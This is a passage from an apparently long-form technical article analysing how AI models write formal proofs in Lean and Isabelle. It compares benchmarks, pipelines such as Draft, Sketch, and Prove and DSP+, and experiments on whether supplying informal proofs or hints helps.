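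Some failures clearly occurred at the encoding step. In one problem, the models had to prove that a way of measuring sets that adds up correctly over finitely many disjoint sets also does so over infinitely many. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both split the infinite union into its first n sets and a remainder whose measure shrinks to zero. Claude used Mathlib's lemmas for non-negative real numbers throughout, and its proof passed. Gemini applied lemmas about distances between ordinary real numbers, which caused type mismatches. On an algebraic geometry problem, Claude had the right strategy but failed because it relied on Lean's type class inference to find a required property, and the inference failed. GPT-5.2 established the property explicitly.

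By late October 2026, three Claude models and the specialized system AlephProver had scored 100% on the current version of this benchmark, Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026). Its 100 problems and its rules differ from those used in March, so these scores can't be compared with the 33.5%. On the current version, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February, solves 26% of the problems and its newer Gemini 4 Argon solves 99%, with the same tools and 40-turn limit. Being able to run Lean is therefore not enough by itself. Newer models may be better at using the feedback, at the mathematics, or at both, but the scores don't show which because the models also have to find the argument themselves.

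A model can also score low on this leaderboard because it fails to submit proofs. DeepSeek V4 scores only 16%, although nearly every proof it submits is correct. It usually runs out of turns without submitting anything, even though the program warns it repeatedly and makes submission the only available tool on the last turn.

### Is building supporting theory encoding or mathematics?

The hardest AutoformBench tasks required a lot of code besides the proof of the theorem. Arnal and colleagues analyzed Astra's 281 accepted solutions and discarded any code that the final proofs didn't use. The median solution had 300 lines of proof code, including 20 supporting lemmas and 3 new definitions, and the longest had 2,640 lines. Across all the solutions, 94% of the code was in supporting declarations and 6% was in the proofs that the tasks asked for. Fewer models tended to solve the tasks for which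 Astra's solutions were longer (a correlation of −0.84).

The 94% overstates how much theory was missing from Mathlib. People who write Lean often divide a long proof into lemmas, so some of these lemmas must be steps of the textbook's proof rather than missing theory. The new definitions are better evidence of missing theory, and 73% of the solutions contained at least one. A proof's length also doesn't establish why the task was hard, since a difficult argument and missing theory can both make a proof long.

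One problem on the ProofBench leaderboard, an exercise from Hartshorne's *Algebraic Geometry*, is to prove, roughly, that cutting a geometric object with one more equation lowers its dimension by exactly one. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, wrote about 450 lines on the dimension theory of rings before it proved the statement. AlephProver failed on the same problem with a $75 limit and later solved it for $113.

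This work can reasonably be counted as encoding, because the theory is standard and an algebraist would accept an informal proof that just cited it. Models can also usually supply the argument themselves. Removing the textbook proof barely changed AutoformBench scores, and in 38 of the 42 tasks that Sol solved three times, its proofs followed the same broad mathematical route, though the Lean code could be very different. In one task on Bézout's theorem, which concerns the number of points two curves share, Claude Opus 5 first wrote 442 lines and left the central part unfinished. Inside Claude Code, it wrote 1,740 lines and completed the proof.

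However, besides translating the text, the agent has to choose definitions that later proofs can use, decide how general each lemma should be, and prove facts that the textbook takes for granted. Proving those facts takes arguments that the model may not have. A grader who marks the informal proof as correct wouldn't notice that they were missing, because the informal proof didn't have to include them.

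One way to decide is to ask whether a better library would turn the failure into a success. If it would, the model had the main argument, though it may have lacked the proof of some standard lemma. TheoremBench's experiment with added assumptions comes close to testing this. In an example from Pham and colleagues, the theorem is that the number of Sylow p-subgroups of a finite group (its largest subgroups whose size is a power of the prime p) divides the index of any one of them, P. The added assumption is that this number equals the index of P's normalizer, a subgroup that contains P. The prover then needs only the fact that the index of a larger subgroup divides the index of a smaller one inside it.

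The small DeepSeek-Prover-V2 rose from 5.3% to 26.3% when it could assume the lemmas, which is consistent with proving 3 and then 15 of 57 theorems. Missing lemmas therefore explain at least some of the failures, but 42 theorems remained unproved even with the lemmas. The test used only small models without feedback from Lean, and a strong agent might prove many of these lemmas itself.

In the formula, a failure to build supporting theory lowers E, because the model had an acceptable informal argument but no formal proof. E therefore depends on the library as well as the model. Adding the missing dimension theory to Mathlib would raise E for every model on problems like Hartshorne's, even if no model got better at writing Lean.

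### What can a single attempt tell us?

GPT-5.6 Sol is much better at formalizing an argument it already has than its results without tools suggest. Without tools, it proved 2.6% of the AutoformBench theorems when given an informal proof in the prompt. That looks about as bad as the models from a year earlier, such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which encoded at most 8% of its correct FATE-H arguments.

The error counts from single attempts have the same limitation, so they are a poor guide to where an agent will get stuck. The FATE proofs were full of invented names and bad syntax, but Lean reports both as soon as the code runs, and these errors are often the easiest for an agent to fix. In AutoformBench, an agent could fix every name and still have hundreds of lines of missing theory to write.

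But we can't assume the FATE models would have done nearly as well as Sol if they had been able to run Lean. Claude Opus 4.5 is newer than any of them, and it solved only a third of FormalProofBench with 40 turns. DeepSeek-V3.2, also newer, gained just eight MathAdv theorems from three turns of feedback.

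## Does supplying the informal proof help a model write the formal one?

Supplying an informal proof has usually helped only a little and has sometimes hurt. In an Isabelle system from 2022, human proofs added 22 successes on 488 competition problems. In that system's Lean successor in 2025, human proofs produced no overall gain. On AutoformBench, removing the textbook proof barely changed strong agents' scores. Those agents probably know the mathematics already or can work it out, whereas weaker models often can't use a good argument even when they have one.

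### What could such an experiment show?

If a model fails because it has no argument, giving it one should raise its formal score. If it fails because it can't encode arguments, the score should hardly move. The formula from the first section, F = I·E + (1 − I)·R, makes this more exact. A correct proof in the prompt raises I to 1, provided the model follows it, and F then equals E. If E and R are the same for every problem, the gain is

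E − F = (1 − I)(E − R)

Supplying the informal proof can distinguish two models with the same formal score. The two invented models from the first section both score 3.5% in Lean. The one that finds arguments for 70% of the problems but encodes only 5% of those arguments would gain 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5 percentage points. The one that finds arguments for 5% of the problems and encodes 70% of them would gain 0.95 × 0.7, or 66.5 points.

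A small gain is harder to interpret, because it can mean either that the model rarely lacks an argument or that it rarely manages to encode one. Suppose a much better model has an argument for 95% of the problems and encodes 60% of its arguments. It scores 57%, and supplying the proofs would add only 3 points. The model that encodes 5% of its arguments also gains very little, but it scores at most 5%. We therefore need the score as well as the gain to tell the two cases apart.

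E can also change when the prompt contains a proof. A written proof divides the theorem into steps and suggests which intermediate results to state, which can help even a model that already had the idea. So a gain doesn't prove that the model lacked the idea. But a proof written for people may skip steps or appeal to a picture, and a model that follows it may do worse than it would with its own argument. The proof in the prompt may also be wrong, which mattered in one of these experiments.

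### Draft, Sketch, and Prove

Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, ran an early version of the experiment in Isabelle. They used miniF2F, the set of mostly high-school competition problems, and collected a human proof for each of its 488 problems. Their system works in three stages:

1. **Draft.** The system takes the human proof, or a language model writes 100 proofs of its own.
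2. **Sketch.** Codex, a 2022 OpenAI model for writing code (not the later coding agent of the same name), turns the informal proof into a formal outline. The outline states the intermediate steps but leaves out their proofs.
3. **Prove.** An automated prover tries 11 common tactics on each step and then calls Sledgehammer. The theorem counts as proved only if every step succeeds.

One of the problems is to show that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a. The informal proof completes the square. Since (a − 5/28)² can't be negative, neither can a² − (10/28)a + (5/28)². Multiplying by 28 shows that 28a² − 10a + 25/28 isn't negative either, and 25/28 is less than 1. The original sketch is in Isabelle, but a Lean version would look much the same:

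```lean
example (a : ℝ) : 10 * a ≤ 28 * a ^ 2 + 1 := by
  have c1 : (a - 5 / 28) ^ 2 = a ^ 2 - 10 / 28 * a + (5 / 28) ^ 2 := by sorry
  have c2 : 0 ≤ a ^ 2 - 10 / 28 * a + (5 / 28) ^ 2 := by sorry
  have c3 : 0 ≤ 28 * a ^ 2 - 10 * a + 25 / 28 := by sorry
  sorry
```

- `c1` expands the square.
- `c2` states that the expanded form isn't negative, which follows from `c1` because squares are never negative.
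- `c3` is `c2` multiplied by 28.
- The last `sorry` replaces the conclusion, which follows from `c3` because 25/28 < 1.

The only mathematical idea is the choice of 5/28, which the informal proof provides. The rest is routine, since `ring` proves `c1` and `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities, proves `c3` and the conclusion.

The table compares the full method with versions that each lack one part. The last column gives the number of successes on all 488 problems, half of which make up the test set. The drafts come from Codex or Minerva, a family of Google models trained on mathematical text.

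| Set-up | Test set | All 488 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Automated prover alone | 20.9% | 95 |
| Full method, human proofs | 39.3% | 200 |
| Full method, drafts by the largest Minerva | 38.9% | 199 |
| Full method, drafts by the middle-sized Minerva | 37.7% | 199 |
| Full method, drafts by Codex | 35.3% | 185 |
| Human proofs, no comments in the sketch | 36.5% | 181 |
| No informal proof at all | 34.0% | 178 |
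| Human proofs, no automated prover | 30.3% | 154 |

The full method raised the number of theorems the automated prover proved from 95 to 200. When Codex wrote the sketches without an informal proof, the total was 178, so the human proofs account for only 22 of the 105 extra theorems.

Even those 22 depended mostly on comments in the example sketches. The comments copy each piece of the informal proof next to the matching formal step, and Codex imitates this layout. When Jiang, Welleck and colleagues removed the comments but kept the human proofs at the top of the prompt, the total fell to 181, only three more than with no informal proof. The proof seems to have helped more by giving the model a structure to translate line by line than by supplying a missing idea.

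Without the automated prover, Codex had to write every detail itself, and the total fell to 154, a larger drop than removing the informal proof caused. Every problem came with a human proof, so the value of I should be close to 1. That puts E at about 32% without the prover and 41% with it. Most failures therefore occurred after the system had a correct argument.

Drafts by the largest Minerva model led to 199 proved theorems, almost the same as the 200 from human proofs. Drafts by the middle-sized model also led to 199, although that model is weaker at mathematics. Jiang, Welleck and colleagues suggest that better drafts no longer led to more proved theorems because the later stages had become the limiting factor.

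Doubling the number of sketches to 200 per problem put the Minerva drafts ahead of the human proofs, with 209 problems solved to 203. The human proofs were probably no worse as mathematics, but there was only one per problem, so the system had to translate it 200 times, while Minerva supplied 100 different drafts. If one argument is awkward to formalize, another may be easier.

One Olympiad problem fits this explanation. It asks for a proof that (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is always in lowest terms. The system failed with the human proof and succeeded with a draft by Minerva, which ran Euclid's algorithm in two explicit steps:

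- 21n + 4 = 1·(14n + 3) + (7n + 1)
- 14n + 3 = 2·(7n + 1) + 1

Any common divisor of the two original numbers must divide 7n + 1, and therefore 1. Isabelle's general-purpose tactic `auto` proved both equations. The researchers suspect that the human proof left gaps too large for the automated prover to fill.

A draft didn't have to be correct to help. Of 50 Minerva drafts that had led to accepted formal proofs, the researchers found that only 29 were fully correct. Another 16 contained a clear mistake, and 5 were nonsense that restated the conclusion. In 13 of the 21 flawed cases, the automated prover had found most of the proof on its own. In the other 8, Codex skipped or corrected the bad step while writing the sketch. So R, the success rate without a correct informal argument, was well above zero in this system, and a higher R leaves less room for a correct proof to improve the success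 rate.

### Why did human proofs stop helping?

In 2025, Cao and colleagues rebuilt the method in Lean as DSP+, with newer models at every stage. A reasoning model, by default QwQ-32B from Alibaba, reads the formal statement and writes a short draft, mostly in equations. DeepSeek-V3 turns the draft into a sketch and notes which earlier facts each step should need. A program removes any line of the sketch that has a syntax error or replaces the line with `sorry`. BFS-Prover, a small model that suggests one tactic at a time, then works through the steps with `aesop`, Lean's search tactic.

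Human proofs gave DSP+ no overall gain on miniF2F, whether the researchers put them in the draft stage or the sketch stage. The model's own draft also contributed little. With 128 attempts per problem, the system solved 181 of the 244 test problems by default and, by the counts in the paper, 175 when DeepSeek-V3 wrote the sketch without a draft.

The simplest explanation is that these models can already do high-school competition mathematics, so a human proof rarely gives them new information. Solutions to many miniF2F problems are also online and may have been in the models' training data. In 2022, Codex probably lacked the informal argument more often than these models do.

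A correct argument should still help on the hardest problems. One Olympiad problem in the set concerns a function f from positive integers to positive integers with f(n + 1) > f(f(n)) for every n, and asks for a proof that f(n) = n. The reasoning model's draft asserted without justification that f(1) = 1, then assumed f(k) = k for all earlier k. It skipped the difficult part, which is ruling out larger values such as f(1) = 5. According to Cao and colleagues, the later stages translate drafts faithfully, so they can't correct a wrong one. This failure is clearly mathematical, but there were too few such cases, or too few that a human proof could fix, to raise the total.

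Some correct standard solutions are hard to translate. For another competition problem, the usual solution reads the answer off the graphs of two functions. Lean has no direct equivalent of reading a graph, so a model would have to argue from where the functions increase and decrease. The original problem was multiple-choice, and its published solution isn't fully rigorous.

The proof and the formal statement can also disagree. One miniF2F problem gives the equation

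log₂(log₁₆ n) = log₄(log₄ n)

and asks for the sum of the digits of n. The textbook answer is 13, from n = 256. The Lean version required only n > 0, and in Lean the logarithm of 0 is 0. With n = 1, both sides of the equation are therefore 0, and the digit sum is 1. The textbook proof splits the logarithm of a quotient into a difference, which in Lean requires log₄ n to be nonzero. That step can't be proved, because n = 1 is a counterexample to the whole theorem. DSP+ exposed the mistake by leaving the step unproved, and its developers found eight faulty statements in the test set this way. A better informal proof would not have helped with any of them.

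### What happens when only single steps remain?

A sketch with all the right steps is close to the most help a model can get with the argument, because the argument is already in Lean and the model only has to prove one small claim at a time. Differences in success must then come mostly from the ability to write Lean. When Cao and colleagues took BFS-Prover out of the last stage and left only the search with common tactics, the number of problems solved fell from 181 (74.2%) to 116 (47.5%). Removing the draft had reduced the number solved by six.

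The quality of the sketches made little difference to how many problems the system solved with 1,024 attempts. After the program had removed the lines with errors, an average of 84% of DeepSeek-V3's lines remained, compared with 63% of QwQ-32B's. Yet the system solved 194 problems with DeepSeek-V3 writing the sketches and 193 with QwQ-32B. A strong prover in the last stage could evidently make up for a sketch with many gaps, at least over many attempts.

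A step that looks trivial on paper can still be difficult in Lean. The DSP+ paper lists three:

- π is greater than 3.1415.
- If x and y are natural numbers with xy = 81, then x is 1, 3, 9, 27 or 81.
- If a and b are integers and a + √b = 7 + √11, then a = 7 and b = 11.

These are difficult for different reasons. Mathlib already contains the bound on π, so that step is easy for a model that knows the lemma's name or can look it up, and a lot of work otherwise. The claim about 81 requires a bound on x and then a check of every case. The last one depends on an argument that most readers would never write down. Moving a to the other side and squaring gives b = (7 − a)² + 11 + 2(7 − a)√11. Since √11 is irrational, its coefficient must be zero, so a = 7, and then b = 11.

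Cutting a proof into steps can also go wrong in a way that has nothing to do with mathematics. In one problem, m and n have greatest common divisor 6 and least common multiple 126. The sketch defines b as n/6 and needs the fact that n = 6b, which holds because 6 divides n. To hand this step to a separate prover, a program might copy it into a theorem of its own:

```lean
-- inside the original proof
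let b := n / 6
have step4b : n = 6 * b := by sorry

-- copied out as a separate theorem
theorem step4b (m n : ℕ) (h₀ : m.gcd n = 6) (h₁ : m.lcm n = 126)
    (b : ℕ := n / 6) : n = 6 * b := by sorry
```

- In the original proof, `let b := n / 6` fixes the value of b.
- In the separate theorem, `(b : ℕ := n / 6)` only gives b a default value, which Lean uses if nobody specifies another one.
- The copied theorem therefore claims that n = 6b for every natural number b, which is false.

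Cao and colleagues avoided the problem by letting BFS-Prover work inside Lean's own search, where the definition of b is still available.

### Did supplied solutions make provers worse?

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *FormalMATH*, report that informal solutions lowered the success rate of specialized provers. FormalMATH is a set of 5,560 Lean statements, from high-school Olympiad problems to undergraduate theorems. For this experiment they used 425 of them and two versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. The SFT version had learned from example proofs, and the RL version had further training by reinforcement learning. Both had seen all three kinds of prompt in training:

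- The plain prompt asks the model to complete the Lean code.
- The commented prompt asks it to write an explanatory comment before each line, so the model produces its own informal reasoning.
- The guided prompt asks for the same comments but also contains an informal solution.

The table gives the share of problems solved with up to 3,200 attempts each.

| Prompt | SFT version | RL version |
|---|---|---|
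| Plain | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Commented | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Guided | 49.2% | 51.2% |

The guided prompt differs from the commented one only in the added solution, so these are the two to compare. With the solution, the SFT version solved about six fewer of the 425 problems and the RL version about two fewer. These differences are small enough that chance could explain them, especially for the RL version. The guided prompt still did better than the plain one, so "lowered the success rate" is true only relative to the commented prompt, where the model writes its own comments.

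The choice of problems also left little room for a gain. Yu and colleagues picked the 425 so that the RL version could solve about half of them in a few attempts, and supplying a solution could not help on that half. The other problems were very hard, since raising the number of attempts from 32 to 3,200 improved the RL version's score with the plain prompt by only about two points.

The quality of the solutions is a more serious problem. The paper gives an example in which the commented prompt succeeded and the guided one failed, on the theorem that no integers x and y satisfy x³ + y⁴ = 7. With the commented prompt, the model looked at remainders after division by 13. Cubes leave 0, 1, 5, 8 or 12, and fourth powers leave 0, 1, 3 or 9. No sum of one number from each list leaves remainder 7, so the equation has no integer solution.

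The supplied solution takes remainders modulo 7 instead of 13, which can't work. It claims that no combination of remainders fits, but if x and y are both multiples of 7, x³ + y⁴ and 7 both leave remainder 0. It also omits 4 from the possible remainders of a fourth power. Yu and colleagues call the guided attempt correct at a high level and blame missing detail, because the code never gave the tactic `omega` the exact remainders it needed. But no amount of detail would have completed the proof, because the argument Lean rejected was wrong, and the model would have been better off without the supplied solution.

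The other supplied solution printed in the paper isn't a proof either. The theorem is that some number is a sum of 2,017 squares in at least 2,017 ways. The solution argues only that there are many combinations to choose from, so following it wouldn't show a model how to prove the theorem. A proof would compare the number of combinations with the number of possible sums. The number of ways to choose 2,017 different numbers up to N grows like N²⁰¹⁷, while the sum of their squares is at most 2017·N², so for large N some sum must occur at least 2,017 times.

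The conclusion in the paper's abstract is that human-written reasoning adds noise to formal proving. Two examples don't establish how many of the solutions are faulty, but they make that conclusion hard to accept as a general rule, because the experiment can't separate the effect of informal guidance from the effect of bad guidance.

Yu and colleagues also measured perplexity, which rose from 1.93 with the commented prompt to 5.07 with the guided one. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among five equally likely options. Yu and colleagues attribute the increase to a mismatch between the steps of informal reasoning and Lean's tactics, but a wrong solution could also make the next line hard to predict.

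### A hint instead of a proof

Yuan and colleagues gave models hints instead of full proofs. Each hint, added to the Lean prompt, was the correct answer to one of their multiple-choice questions and named the theorem or strategy most useful for the problem. The hints improved the Lean scores of two general-purpose models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1, but substantially lowered those of two specialized provers, Goedel-Prover-SFT and its variant Goedel-Prover-DPO.

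For the random-walk problem described earlier, the hint is the optional stopping theorem. It applies to martingales, which are random quantities whose expected next value always equals their present one. Under certain conditions, a martingale has the same average when the process stops as it had at the start. Most of the proof is still left to do. Let Sₙ be the position after n steps, p the probability of a step up, and r = (1 − p)/p. The solver has to find two martingales, r^Sₙ and Sₙ − n(2p − 1). The first gives the probability of reaching each barrier, and the second turns those probabilities into the average time. In Lean, the model must also prove that both are martingales and that the theorem's conditions hold.

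The Goedel models did not gain the most from the hints, which suggests that missing ideas were not the main obstacle. These models had scored close to chance on the multiple-choice questions, so the hints should have been new to them on most problems. DeepSeek-V3.2's Lean score improved even though it had already answered most of the questions correctly without help. The result depended less on whether a model lacked the information than on whether it could use advice in prose.

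Training could account for this. Specialized provers learn from prompts in a particular format, and an unfamiliar paragraph of English may disrupt their learned proof patterns. The provers in the FormalMATH experiment had seen informal solutions in training, and their performance fell much less when the prompt contained one. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models, problems and kinds of help all differed.

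The effect on the general-purpose models is ambiguous too. A hint could supply a missing idea, or it could steer a model that knows several approaches toward one that is easier to formalize. Yuan and colleagues also didn't give the models a full proof, so the experiment can't show how many more theorems the models would have proved with one.

### Does it help to write the proof first?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MathCoPilot*, compared having a model work directly from a Lean statement with having it write an informal proof sketch first and then translate it. They did this to choose among methods for MathCoPilot, a system in which a mathematician edits a plan of the proof while AI agents fill in the steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 each tried both methods on 21 FormalMATH problems, three from each of seven topics, for a total of 126 attempts.

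Writing the informal proof first roughly doubled the strict pass rate. But there were only 21 problems, so each one counts for almost five percentage points, and a model could double its score by solving six problems instead of three.

The models received no new information in this test, so the improvement can't come from an idea someone else supplied. Writing in prose may have helped them find an argument, which raises I, or organize one they would have found anyway, which raises E. Part of the doubling may also come from the direct method lowering the models' performance. The FATE models worked out an informal proof before writing Lean without being asked, and a prompt that sends a model straight to the formal statement could discourage this.

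The FormalMATH provers showed a similar but smaller benefit. When asked to comment on each line, the SFT version solved about 15 more problems than with the plain prompt, and the RL version solved 8 more. Since *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* proved 19 fewer theorems without its comments, the two results together suggest that informal reasoning is most useful when it is closely tied to the code. A model's own reasoning has an advantage here because the model can choose steps that it is able to write in Lean.

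Zhang and colleagues also tested models on two theorems about the accuracy of numerical methods for partial differential equations. Claude Opus 4.7 produced a verified proof on every attempt when the Lean statement was well formed, and GPT-5.4 did nearly as well. Both models failed when the statement was written for an incompatible version of Lean or its library. The mathematics had not changed, so these failures can't be due to a missing idea.

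### Do strong agents need the textbook?

The best test of current models is AutoformBench, where Arnal and colleagues found that removing the textbook proof barely changed the scores.

These agents score too high for a small gain to mean that they can't formalize any argument. Claude Opus 5, for example, solved 62% of the tasks in the main test. If it formalized about 62% of the arguments it had, and never succeeded without one, a three-point gain from the textbook proof would mean that it lacked an argument for only about 5% of the theorems. The theorems are standard results from openly available sources, so the models may well have read these proofs or similar ones in training. GPT-5.6 Sol tends to take the same mathematical route in repeated runs, which fits this explanation.

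But this estimate covers only theorems that the agent can encode. If it can't build the supporting theory for a task, it fails with or without the textbook proof, even if it understands the argument. A missing idea could therefore go unnoticed on the 59 tasks that no model solved. Most of the 129 tasks that every model solved are probably easy enough that a strong model wouldn't need the proof. The proof is most likely to matter on the remaining 153 tasks, which some models solved and others didn't.

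Totals can also be nearly equal when individual results change in both directions. Claude Opus 5's total rose by only 7 tasks when it ran in Claude Code, but it gained 20 and so must have lost 13. A textbook proof could likewise help on some theorems and mislead the agent on others, with little effect on the total. To tell this apart from no effect, we would need the results for each task, preferably over several runs.

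A textbook proof also gives little guidance on the supporting definitions and lemmas that make up most of an agent's code. More formal help can make a larger difference, at least for small provers. In the TheoremBench experiment, the small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved about five times as many theorems when it could assume the earlier results, already stated in Lean. An informal proof might mention the same results by name, but the prover would still have to state and prove them. No one has yet tested the same strong agent with each kind of help on the same theorems. Such a test would show how much of the remaining difficulty lies in those lemmas.

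## Are finding a proof and formalizing it separate abilities?

Finding a proof and formalizing it are separate enough that a model can be good at one and poor at the other, and several successful systems use a different model for each. But the two abilities are connected. An agent that can run Lean may change its argument in response to an error message. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof found proofs of Olympiad problems by searching in Lean, without writing an informal argument first.

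### Do the same models do well at both?

In MathAdv, Yuan and colleagues give both a direct-answer score and a Lean score for ten models or set-ups, and the rank correlation between the two scores is about zero. DeepSeek-V3.2 came first on direct answers and ninth in Lean. If a single ability lay behind both tasks, the best models at one should usually be among the best at the other.

Some of this comes from mixing general-purpose models with specialized provers. Training in Lean raises the formal proof score and general training raises the informal one, so the two scores can look unrelated in a mixed group even if they rise together within each kind of model.

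FATE reports a similar reversal. DeepSeek-R1 wrote far more correct informal proofs than DeepSeek-Prover-V2, but Prover-V2 did better in Lean. This was true even on the FATE-M exercises, where both models proved enough theorems for a fair comparison.

Because the models' Lean code nearly always followed their prose, Jiang and colleagues conclude that the two stages are largely decoupled. That fairly describes a single attempt without access to Lean, where a model gets no new information after finishing the prose.

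### Three models from one base

The same researchers compared three models that DeepSeek built from one base model. DeepSeek-V3 is a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-R1 had further training to reason at length, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had further training to write Lean. On FATE-H, V3 gave a correct informal argument for 40% of the problems, Prover-V2 for 39% and R1 for 71%.

The three models often began with the same idea. They differed in what they did when that idea ran into trouble:

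- V3 tended to skip the hard part. Asked to prove that a certain polynomial generates a prime ideal, it reduced the problem to showing that the polynomial is irreducible, which is the main difficulty, and then called that a known result.
- Prover-V2 went into more detail but often changed direction without finding out what was wrong.
- R1 could sometimes locate a flaw and repair it. Jiang and colleagues call this effective reflection.

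The problem appears in Prover-V2's attempt to prove that no group of 56 elements is simple, meaning that every such group has a normal subgroup other than itself and the identity. The hard case is a group with eight subgroups of size 7. Those subgroups contain 8 × 6 = 48 elements besides the identity, so only 8 elements remain, and these must form the group's only subgroup of size 8. A subgroup that is the only one of its size is normal, which completes the proof. Prover-V2 reached this argument, declared it incorrect, tried a different approach that contained a counting error, and then returned to counting.

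R1 made a mistake too, in its proof about groups with 1,785 elements. It narrowed the problem to eight cases, worked out the size of a subgroup in one of them, and later used that size as if it held in all eight.

The comparison with V3 suggests that training in Lean didn't damage Prover-V2's informal reasoning, since Prover-V2 did about as well as V3 and only lacked the improvement that R1 gained. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the specialized training caused the gap with R1. R1 was trained for reasoning, so its lead may be due more to that training than to any effect of Lean on Prover-V2. V3 also wrote very little prose, which may have lowered its score. Longer outputs alone don't explain R1's lead, since Kimina-Prover averaged more tokens per attempt on FATE-H than R1 (21,000 versus 17,300) but had correct arguments for only 35% of the problems.

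### A Reasoner and a Prover

Liang and colleagues built a system on the assumption that the two abilities belong in different models. Their paper, also published as *Decoupling Reasoning from Proving*, calls the models the Reasoner and the Prover. The system works in three stages:

1. The Reasoner, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives a theorem in Lean. The prompt tells it to devise a complete proof strategy and then break the strategy into lemmas, which it states in Lean without proofs.
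2. The Prover, a small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, makes up to 128 attempts to prove each lemma. The system discards any lemma that the Prover can't prove.
3. A model writes a proof of the original theorem with the proved lemmas available. The researchers first used DeepSeek-Prover-V2 here too, but it tended to ignore the lemmas and start again from scratch. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were much better at using them.

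One of the theorems comes from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It asks for all functions f from integers to integers such that f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b. The Reasoner's first lemma would look something like this in Lean:

```lean
theorem prop_f_f_x (f : ℤ → ℤ)
    (hf : ∀ a b, f (2 * a) + 2 * f b = f (f (a + b))) (x : ℤ) :
    f (f x) = 2 * f x + f 0 := by sorry
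```

This follows by setting a = 0 and b = x in the assumption `hf`. The other lemmas build on it:

- f(2x) = 2f(x) − f(0), from setting a = x and b = 0 and using the first lemma.
- f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) − f(0), from putting the first two lemmas into the original equation.
- f(x) = cx + f(0) for some integer c, because f now changes by the same amount at every step.
- c is 0 or 2, from putting this form into the first lemma.

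The solutions are f(x) = 0 and f(x) = 2x + k for any integer k. Each lemma is a short calculation, and the mathematical idea lies in choosing the lemmas. In three attempts, the largest version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 instead substituted many values into the equation and left the rest to Lean's automatic tactics. In one attempt, it wrote that f(x) = 2x + f(0) without first showing that f is linear.

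The system solved five non-geometry IMO problems from 2000 to 2024. That is a small share of 25 years of problems, but it was a clear improvement in mid-2025, because no open-source prover had previously reported solving any problem in that set.

The two models only partly separate finding a proof from encoding it. The Prover receives the Reasoner's lemma statements but not its explanation of the strategy, so the Prover has to find an argument for each lemma as well as write it in Lean. Liang and colleagues found that hard lemmas were the main obstacle. When they proved those lemmas by hand or assumed them, the system solved many more problems. They don't say how many more, and it's unclear from this result whether the Prover couldn't find the arguments or couldn't write them in Lean.

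A problem from the 2024 IMO illustrates this. The task is to show that a must be an even integer if the sum of the rounded-down values of a, 2a, …, na is divisible by n for every positive integer n. The system proved almost all of this, but not that a must be 0 if it lies between −1 and 1. The argument is short when a is strictly between 0 and 1. At the first n for which na is at least 1, the earlier terms all round down to 0 and the last to 1, so the sum is 1, which isn't divisible by n because n is at least 2. The Prover may not have found this argument, or it may have found it but been unable to handle the sums and rounding in Lean.

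*Discover and Prove*, by Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), divides the work at a different point. When a problem asks for a value as well as a proof, a general-purpose model finds the value in prose, checks and corrects its own solution, and inserts the value into the Lean statement. Goedel-Prover-V2 then tries to prove the statement. On PutnamBench problems of this kind, language models got over 80% of the answers right, while the complete system proved 19 of about 340 theorems. Because the right answer was usually available, most of the failures must have come at the proving stage, though a model can find the right answer without having a correct proof.

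### Does training in Lean weaken informal reasoning?

Liang and colleagues blame the way developers train provers. Reinforcement learning typically rewards a prover only when Lean accepts its proof. A brute-force proof gets the same reward as an insightful one and is often easier to find on simple problems. The model therefore learns to split goals into trivial pieces and call automatic tactics on them, which fails on Olympiad problems.

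Liang and colleagues illustrate the habit with a proof by Kimina-Prover. The task is to show that if the product of three consecutive positive integers is 8 times their sum, then their squares add up to 77. A person might write the condition as a(a + 1)(a + 2) = 24(a + 1), cancel a + 1, and solve a(a + 2) = 24 to get a = 4. Kimina-Prover showed that a is at most 6 and had Lean try every case. The proof is valid, and it is sensible in Lean because a single command checks all six cases, though Liang and colleagues call it a lucky guess.

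Their more direct evidence compares a small Kimina-Prover with the general mathematical model it started from, on problems that don't involve Lean. Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 78.7% on the MATH benchmark. On the 2024 AIME, a high-school competition, it fell from 16.7% to 11.0% with one attempt and from 46.7% to 40.9% with sixteen. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each AIME drop is about two problems. This version of Kimina-Prover also learned by imitating a larger prover, as "Distill" in its name indicates, so the drops may not come from the success-only reward. Asperti and colleagues note that ordinary training on examples also sometimes suppresses reasoning behavior a model had before.

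The results from MathAdv point both ways. Yuan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 before and after its training in proving theorems:

| Version | Lean proof | Direct answer | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.25% | 25.9% | 53.1% |
| After learning from example proofs | 9.06% | 32.1% | 32.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.25% | 37.0% | 33.9% |
| Same model with a search procedure | 16.56% | 42.0% | 38.7% |

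Direct answers improved along with Lean proofs, as they should if practice in Lean strengthens mathematical reasoning generally, but the rise from 25.9% to 37.0% is only about nine questions out of about 81. The score for direct answers is also five points higher in the last row, though a search procedure for Lean proofs shouldn't improve answers in prose, so differences of this size may come from chance or from details of the set-up. The multiple-choice test had more than 290 questions, and the fall in that score is too large to be chance. It could reflect a loss of mathematical knowledge, or only of the ability to answer questions in that format.

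*Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is evidence against the view that success-only rewards prevent hard reasoning. ByteDance trained this prover as an agent with access to Lean, with a reward of 1 for an accepted proof and −1 for anything else. During training, its success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, and its score on a sample of 200 Putnam problems also rose. Without help from any other model, the trained agent proved 57 of the 100 FATE-H theorems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote correct informal arguments for 39, but it had only one attempt at each theorem, and the agent had many more. Nobody has published the agent's informal scores before and after training, so its prose reasoning could still have become worse.

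### Finding an argument inside Lean

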